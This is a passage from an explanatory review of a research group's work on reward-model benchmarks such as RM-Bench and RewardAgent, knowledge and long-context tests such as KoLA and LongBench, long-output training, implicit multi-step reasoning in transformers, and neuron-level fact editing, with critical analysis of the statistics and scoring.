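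Some developers try to separate content from style by training a reward model to give several scores, as Nemotron-340B does for correctness and verbosity. When Liu and colleagues plotted these scores, the correctness score clearly separated right from wrong answers only in the safety set. In mathematics and code, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily, so scoring correctness separately had not solved the harder problem of finding the error.

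### DPO models as reward models

A model trained with DPO can also serve as a reward model. Its implied reward for an answer y to a prompt x is β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)), plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Here π is the trained model and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from which training started.

Liu and colleagues compared DPO models with ordinary reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, trained on the same four preference datasets. The figures are percentages.

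| Training data | Ordinary, average | DPO, average | DPO without reference, average | Ordinary, hard | DPO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 | 62.1 | 54.4 | 49.7 | 69.6 |
| StackExchange | 56.9 | 59.9 | 53.6 | 23.7 | 37.2 |
| Nectar | 54.1 | 58.8 | 44.6 | 45.4 | 25.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 52.2 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 15.5 | 29.5 |

The DPO models had higher averages on all four datasets, but only when the researchers used the reference model. Without it, the score is the log probability of the answer. Each additional token normally lowers the score and familiar wording raises it, whether or not the answer is correct. Dividing by the reference probability removes much of this effect.

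The paper concludes that DPO models have more potential as reward models, but the results on hard pairs make that less certain. On Nectar, the DPO model was more accurate when styles matched (64.3 percent against 55.5) but 20 points less accurate on hard pairs. It was better at recognising correct content but more affected by style.

### Do the scores predict training results?

RM-Bench helps developers choose a reward model only if its scores predict how good the resulting policy model will be. Liu and colleagues tested this with four reward models, each trained on 60,000 examples from a different dataset, and the four policy models trained with them. The policy models were all trained using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with the same settings.

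Policy models whose reward models had higher hard accuracy had smaller score drops when a chat test corrected for length and formatting. The researchers also compared RM-Bench scores with policy performance in mathematics, code and safety. They used hard accuracy for mathematics and safety but normal accuracy for code, because code answers tend to share one style. The correlation was 0.55 (p = 0.07), compared with 0.21 (p = 0.51) for RewardBench.

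The abstract of RM-Bench, including the version Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, says the benchmark "strongly correlates" with policy performance, but the body of the paper calls the correlation moderate. "Moderate" is the better description, though even that is uncertain. The p-values are consistent with 12 data points, one for each reward model in each of the three areas. If those points were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench and from −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench. These intervals overlap too much to show that RM-Bench is the better predictor. The true uncertainty is larger because the points come from only four reward models.

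Some of RM-Bench's safety prompts come from XSTest, which the researchers also used to measure the policy models' safety. Its code prompts come from one extension of HumanEval, and the researchers used another extension to measure the policy models' coding. This overlap may make the correlation look stronger than it would on unrelated tasks.

A larger experiment gave a less favourable result. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 17 reward models to train the same policy model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO. Before this training, the policy model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks.

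| Reward models | RM-Bench score | Policy score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 70.1–71.2 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Nine built on Tulu models, similar prompts | 65.9–69.1 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two built on Tulu, different prompts | 66.1–67.3 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three deliberately poor models | 33.1–56.4 | 38.0–56.4 |

The three best reward models on RM-Bench barely improved the policy model. Among the nine in the second row, the one with the lowest RM-Bench score produced the best policy. RM-Bench identified the very poor reward models but could not rank the good ones. Malik and colleagues attribute much of the difference to whether the reward model and the policy model descend from the same model. They found the same problem with their own benchmark and with RewardBench.

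Benchmark scores were more useful for best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes several answers and the reward model picks one. The three Llama-based reward models did best at this, even though they were poor for training. A developer could therefore reasonably use RM-Bench to choose a reward model for selecting answers, but should run a trial before using it for reinforcement learning.

Malik and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.98 between RM-Bench and the original RewardBench across the 17 models. The deliberately poor models raise this correlation because they score badly on any test, and an overall average can hide differences in hard accuracy. The high correlation therefore does not necessarily contradict the claim that RM-Bench measures something new.

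### Scores since 2024

Reward models have improved much on RM-Bench. The first Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 70.1 percent. Less than two years later, in a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, scored 92.8 percent, and the paper's own method, running on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, scored 91.5 percent. The group's project page, THU-KEG's *RM-Bench*, lists 85.3 percent overall and 80.2 percent hard accuracy for "DPSK-R1", evidently the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.

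If the new Skywork model's score of 92.8 is the usual average of easy, normal and hard accuracy, its hard accuracy must be at least 78 percent, because the other two cannot exceed 100. The finding that leading reward models do worse than chance when style favours the wrong answer is therefore out of date.

It also means RM-Bench has little room left to separate the best models. Zhilin Wang recommended it in June 2025 as the best general test and considered RewardBench saturated at about 95 percent, because errors in the answer labels make a perfect score meaningless. The top scores on RM-Bench are now close to that level. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (March 2026) still treated RM-Bench as an effective alternative to RewardBench, which is fair for weaker models.

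The evidence that models have overfitted to such tests is indirect. RM-Bench's data are public, and its prompts come from older sets that developers know well. *reWordBench* (2025) found that small changes to the input that should not have affected how the answers ranked sometimes lowered leading reward models' accuracy to well below chance. Scores on fixed questions can overstate a model's reliability on new ones. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites doubts about whether accuracy on narrow, fixed datasets predicts results after training.

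### The group's later reward models

Li's group also tried to correct the faults that RM-Bench had exposed. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, with Li as last author, add explicit checks to an ordinary reward model:

r(x, y) = λ · r_RM(x, y) + Σ wᵢ · aᵢ(x, y)

Here r_RM is the ordinary reward, each aᵢ is the result of one check, and λ and the wᵢ are weights, all set to 1 in the experiments. The system, RewardAgent, has two checks, and a language model first reads the prompt and decides which to run.

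1. The factual check finds claims on which two answers differ, writes questions about them, gathers evidence from a search engine or from the language model's own knowledge, and scores each answer.
2. The instruction check extracts requirements such as a word limit, writes a short Python program to test each one, and runs it. The score is the share of requirements met.

On RM-Bench's chat questions, the ordinary reward model ArmoRM had a hard accuracy of 34.6 percent. Adding factual and instruction checks, run by OpenAI's small model GPT-4o mini, raised this to 60.2 percent and raised normal accuracy from 76.7 to 86.0 percent. GPT-4o mini used as a judge on its own scored 15.0 percent on the hard pairs. The improvement came from the factual check. Removing it cut the average of the normal and hard scores from 73.1 to 54.0, while removing the instruction check raised the average slightly.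 Using a search engine instead of the model's own knowledge did not help, which Peng and colleagues suggest may be due to irrelevant search results.

RM-Bench's chat set suits this method unusually well because its wrong answers contain inserted factual errors, and the factual check looks for such differences. The results also depend on how researchers prompt a model. Peng and colleagues measured 50.1 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on the hard chat pairs, but the group's project page, which supplies its own prompt, reports 72.6 percent. By that figure, DeepSeek-R1 alone outperforms RewardAgent.

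Peng and colleagues also tested RewardAgent outside such benchmarks. It selected better answers than ArmoRM from sets of 32, and a model trained with DPO on pairs ranked by RewardAgent did better on several language tests than one trained on ArmoRM's rankings. These results are more relevant to developers than a higher RM-Bench score, though each reward takes more compute because of the extra model calls.

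Yantao Liu and colleagues, again with Li as last author, used direct comparison in PairJudge RM (2025). This model judges two solutions to a mathematics problem together and selects the best of many through a knockout tournament. A tournament among 32 solutions takes 31 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 496.

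## Testing knowledge and the handling of long texts

Before RM-Bench, Li's group had built several tests of language models. The largest was *KoLA* (Knowledge-oriented LLM Assessment; Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested what 28 models knew and what they could do with that knowledge. Li is the last of 35 authors, and the paper names her as the main adviser, who started and organised the project. Jianhui Chen and Yantao Liu, who were first authors on the two safety studies, also worked on it.

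### KoLA's levels and its use of new text

KoLA has 19 tasks at four levels, adapted from a scheme that educators use to classify learning goals:

- Memorising (3 tasks): recalling a fact, such as Wang Guozhen's occupation (poet).
- Understanding (8 tasks): finding entities, relations and events in a text.
- Applying (6 tasks): combining facts, for example to find when Neville Stanton's employer was founded. One of these tasks is KQA Pro, the group's set of questions about a knowledge graph.
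- Creating (2 tasks): continuing a story or news report with plausible events.

A model may answer correctly only because it was trained on the test material. Yu and colleagues therefore based most tasks on Wikipedia, which they assume every model was trained on, and one task at each level on news and fiction from the previous 90 days. They planned a new set every three months, at under $2,000 each, and the paper reports two, from June and September 2023.

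Newly published articles can contain facts that models could have learned from earlier sources. In the first set, annotators found about 2,700 correct facts, of which only 459 were absent from earlier sources. Models could also guess some of the new facts. FLAN-T5, a Google model from 2022, could not have read articles from early 2023, yet it scored 23.2 on the new facts and 20.1 on facts about well-known entities. On the second set, its score for new facts fell to 8.4, so the difficulty also varied between sets.

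Because the tasks use different measures, KoLA reports standardised scores. For each task it computes

z = (model's result − average of all models) / standard deviation,

then stretches all the z values so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 100. A high score therefore means only that a model was far ahead of the others. GPT-4 got 100 for extracting relations from documents, although its raw score there was 32 out of 100.

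### The self-contrast measure

A story can continue in many reasonable ways, which makes it hard to score what a model invents. KoLA has each model write two continuations of the same opening. The model writes the first, T, from the opening alone, and the second, Tₖ, from the opening and a list of the events in the human-written continuation, R. If T and Tₖ are similar, the events the model invented are close to those in R. Because the same model writes both, its writing style should affect the comparison less.

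KoLA measures similarity with Rouge-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed. The score is twice the length of that sequence divided by the total length of both texts. Suppose the opening describes a flood, and the continuations are as follows:

- R: "The mayor opened the school to families"
- T: "The mayor closed the school"
- Tₖ: "The mayor opened the school"

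| Comparison | Shared words | Rouge-L |
|---|---|---|
| T with Tₖ (self-contrast) | 4 | 8/10 = 80% |
| T with R | 4 | 8/12 = 67% |
| Tₖ with R | 5 | 10/12 = 83% |

The paper defines the creation score as the average of the three, here 77 percent. The free continuation reverses the main event but still scores 80 percent on self-contrast, so the measure has trouble with small but decisive errors. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it also penalises sensible continuations that differ from the human one. They report a correlation of 0.61 between self-contrast and human ratings of the texts' faithfulness.

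The published scores do not follow this definition, however. These are results for the new articles in September 2023:

| Model | T with R | Tₖ with R | T with Tₖ | Average | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 23.1 | 47.7 | 25.9 | 32.2 | 58.9 |
| BLOOM | 26.3 | 24.6 | 46.9 | 32.6 | 21.4 |
| Vicuna | 31.2 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 12.7 | 45.9 |

Under the stated formula, GPT-4 and BLOOM would score nearly the same and Vicuna far lower. The published scores instead almost exactly match a formula that subtracts the self-contrast value from the sum of the other two, as do the June results. The rankings therefore appear to penalise the similarity that the measure was designed to reward. This makes the creation results, which count for a quarter of KoLA's overall score, unreliable.

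### What KoLA found

GPT-4 came first overall, and open models generally did worse than commercial ones. Zhipu's models got no obvious advantage from the group's connection with the company. The 130-billion-parameter ChatGLM came eighth in September, and the original GLM-130B came seventeenth.

Among models without instruction tuning, size had a rank correlation of 0.79 with memorisation and 0.02 with applying knowledge. Among tuned models, the correlations were 0.34 and 0.53. Yu and colleagues suggest that tuning brings out the abilities of large models but may harm memory, a possible alignment tax. The evidence for harm is weak because the two groups contain different models, and the sizes of several commercial ones are guesses. Comparing a model with its own tuned version would be better. GLM-130B scored 21.9 on facts about well-known entities and its chat version scored 38.0, which is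 evidence against harm.

KoLA also contains a rare statement on AI policy with Li's name on it. KoLA warns in an appendix that good benchmarks help developers build powerful models, which carry a serious risk of misuse, and calls for stronger regulation and safety control. The remark is brief and the paper has many authors, so it is weak evidence of her own priorities.

### A language model as examiner

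KoLA needed people to annotate new articles every season. *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (Bai, Ying and colleagues, 2023) instead uses a language model for the whole evaluation. Li is twelfth of 13 authors, and Lei Hou is last.

GPT-4 generated ten questions in each of 1,000 subject areas and graded other models' answers without a reference answer. It rated them for accuracy, coherence, factuality and completeness, then gave an overall score from 1 to 5. It also compared answers in pairs. When a model answered well, GPT-4 could generate a follow-up question. Flan-T5 correctly named silicon as the main material in semiconductor devices, but its answer to a follow-up question about silicon's advantages was that silicon is a nonrenewable resource.

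To check the grading, people judged answers to 100 of the questions. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of 0.63 with theirs, compared with 0.32 for the best older automatic measure. In paired comparisons, GPT-4's judgments matched people's 85 percent of the time, while those of the best older measure matched 53 percent of the time.

An examiner model may not reliably grade answers to questions it cannot answer itself. In the researchers' pilot study, GPT-4 graded answers to an existing set of questions and got 18 of 100 judgements wrong, mainly, they believe, because it lacked the knowledge. They therefore had the examiner write the questions. People then checked GPT-4's own answers to 100 of these questions and found no errors. But such an exam covers only the examiner's own knowledge, so it cannot show that another model has more. An examiner that can give a short correct answer may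 also miss a false detail in a long one.

Style can also affect GPT-4's grading. When ChatGPT rephrased Vicuna's answers without changing their quality, GPT-4 tended to prefer the new versions. Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations, which casts doubt on its high marks from GPT-4. GPT-4 gave the 13-billion-parameter model full marks on 90 percent of memory questions, but KoLA ranked it 26th of 28 for memorisation. Part of the gap may arise because KoLA required answers without explanation.

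Bai and colleagues tried to offset such biases by having Claude, ChatGPT, Bard and Vicuna examine one another. The models ranked in that order, which matched a popular ranking based on human votes. Claude was a much stricter examiner than the other three, giving full marks to about 41 percent of the others' answers, while each of them gave full marks to at least 92 percent. Combining the models' votes can cancel preferences that differ between them, but not errors they share.

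Later work suggests that missing knowledge is only part of the problem. In the group's 2025 RewardAgent study, GPT-4o mini judged answers poorly on its own but was useful for checking specific claims, even without a search engine. It had evidently learned many of the relevant facts but did not use them when it simply compared the answers. Judges built on 2026 models also do far better on RM-Bench. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the model and the procedure, so the 85 percent agreement from 2023 should not be applied to other judges.

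### Reading long texts

The group also tests how well models use long documents. *LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023), on which Li is last and co-corresponding author, combines 21 datasets in English and Chinese. The tasks include answering questions, summarising and completing code, and their average length in English is 6,711 words. GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k scored highest of the eight models tested, averaging 44.7 out of 100. Most scores measured overlap with a reference answer, so a correct answer in different words could lose marks.

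*LongBench v2* (2024), by Bai, Tu and colleagues, again with Li as last author, uses multiple-choice questions, partly because model judges are costly and can be biased. Its 503 questions cover texts of 8,000 to 2 million words, including novels, legal documents and whole code repositories. The researchers sent a question back for revision if three smaller models all answered it correctly or if a human expert solved it within three minutes. Two of the models were Zhipu's and the third was GPT-4o mini. This filter lowers these models' scores, so comparing them with other models is not quite fair.

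OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before answering, scored 57.7 percent, GPT-4o 50.1 percent and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus 44.3 percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent. Human experts scored 53.7 percent, but they were allowed to give up after 15 minutes, and some of the texts take hours to read. With 503 questions, the margin of error on o1-preview's score is about 4 points either way, as large as its lead over the experts. The result doesn't show that o1-preview understood long texts better than people who had time to read them.

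Longer inputs did not always help. Qwen2.5-72B scored 4.1 points higher with about 32,000 tokens of relevant passages retrieved by a search step than with up to 128,000 tokens of the full text.

These scores are for models from 2024 and are a poor guide to the much stronger models of late 2026. In January 2026, *Gated Differentiable Working Memory for Long-Context Language Modeling* still included the test in its experiments. The test's builders estimate that about 3 percent of the questions are faulty, so scores in the high nineties would not separate models reliably.

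### Training models to read and write at length

*LongAlign* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2024), on which Li is last author, is a method for fine-tuning models on long inputs. The researchers had Claude 2.1 write tasks and answers for 10,000 texts of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, then mixed these with ordinary short conversations. They packed several examples into one long sequence to avoid leaving processors idle.

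Packing distorts the training loss if every pack counts equally. Suppose one pack holds a single long example and another holds nine short ones, all with answers of the same length. The long example gets half the total weight and each short one gets an eighteenth. LongAlign rescales the losses so that all ten examples count equally. This improved results on long tasks by about 10 percent. Packing or sorting examples by length more than doubled training speed. Adding the long examples raised a 6-billion-parameter ChatGLM model's score from 3.73 to 6.21 out of 10 on 50 long requests, without clearly hurting its performance on short tasks.

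Models that could read 100,000 tokens still rarely wrote more than 2,000 words. *LongWriter* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), also with Li as last author, traced this limit to the length of the answers used in fine-tuning. The team trained GLM-4-9B on three versions of the same data, with answers of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words. The longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words, respectively. The 1,000-word and 2,000-word versions contained 98 and 99.9 percent of the original examples, so a small number of longer answers roughly doubled the model's maximum output.

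To produce longer examples, the researchers used a plan-then-write method called AgentWrite:

1. A model divides the request into paragraphs and gives each a main point and a word count.
2. It writes the paragraphs in order, seeing the plan and everything written so far.

With this method, GPT-4o could write about 20,000 words. Adding 6,000 such texts to the fine-tuning data enabled GLM-4-9B to write more than 10,000 words in a single response. On requests for at least 4,000 words, the model's score for meeting the requested length rose from 0 to 80 out of 100. Generating instructions for existing long texts did not work, perhaps because many of the texts were messy web pages.

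The finding applies to supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning is an alternative to training on longer examples. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) used reinforcement learning with rewards for length, quality and format, and no synthetic or annotated examples. Its model wrote better long texts than models trained by fine-tuning.

### How models combine facts

KoLA can show that a model answers a two-step question, but not how it does so. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied this by training a small GPT-2 model from scratch on artificial facts. Their paper, *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, was presented at NeurIPS with Li as last author. To answer a question such as "In which city is Ann's employer?", the model must find the employer and then its city, without writing down the employer. The researchers controlled which facts appeared in two-step questions during training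 and which appeared only on their own.

The model first memorised its training data. It then learned to answer new two-step questions built from facts it had already used in other two-step questions. Later, it could also use a fact it had seen only on its own, but only as the first step. If a fact had never been the second step in training, the model failed on questions that needed it there, even though it had learned the fact.

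Ye and colleagues adapted activation patching, the method used in the safety neuron study, to find the intermediate answer inside the network. They copied the internal vector for "Ann's employer" into a question about the founder of Bob's school. If the model then named the founder of Ann's employer, the vector must have represented the employer in a form the model could use in other questions. The patching worked mainly in the middle layers.

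In the first stage, the researchers could already read the intermediate answer from the vector 92 percent of the time, but the model could not yet answer new two-step questions. Success on those questions correlated with vectors for the same intermediate answer pointing in similar directions across different questions. This is a useful warning for interpretability research, since a network can contain information without using it.

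It is uncertain how far the result extends to large models. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on arithmetic problems and found that it often learned shortcuts tied to a particular pattern. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) found that the training data needed grows exponentially with the number of reasoning steps.

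### Editing facts neuron by neuron

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to change single facts in pretrained models. Their paper, *Precise Localization of Memories*, was presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR. Li is sixth of its seven authors, and the first author, Haowen Pan, is at the University of Science and Technology of China.

Earlier editing methods such as ROME could change a model's answer about the next Olympic host city from Tokyo to Los Angeles, but the edited model might then also answer "Los Angeles" to other questions about the Olympics. Pan and colleagues argue that these methods locate the subject, here the Olympics, rather than the specific fact.

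Their method, FiNE, scores each neuron by its contribution to the old answer:

contribution = activation × effect of the neuron's output vector on the score for "Tokyo".

A neuron's contribution is its activation multiplied by its effect, so a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and an effect of 2 contributes 1. FiNE selects the neurons with the highest contributions and changes only their output vectors. It does not edit the last layers, in order to protect the model's fluency. The safety neuron study ranked neurons by how much training changed their activations, whereas FiNE ranks them by how strongly they promote a particular word.

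On GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter open model, FiNE and ROME both succeeded on more than 99 percent of edits. When asked about other facts about the same subject, the model edited with FiNE kept its original answer 84 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for ROME. However, the model edited with FiNE produced more repetitive text.

The model rarely applied the edited facts to questions about their logical consequences. It answered only 17.5 percent of these questions correctly, barely more than the 14.8 percent before editing. Placing the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, raised this to 59 percent. Ye's experiments suggest this may be because a model can store a fact and still be unable to use it as a step in a longer inference.
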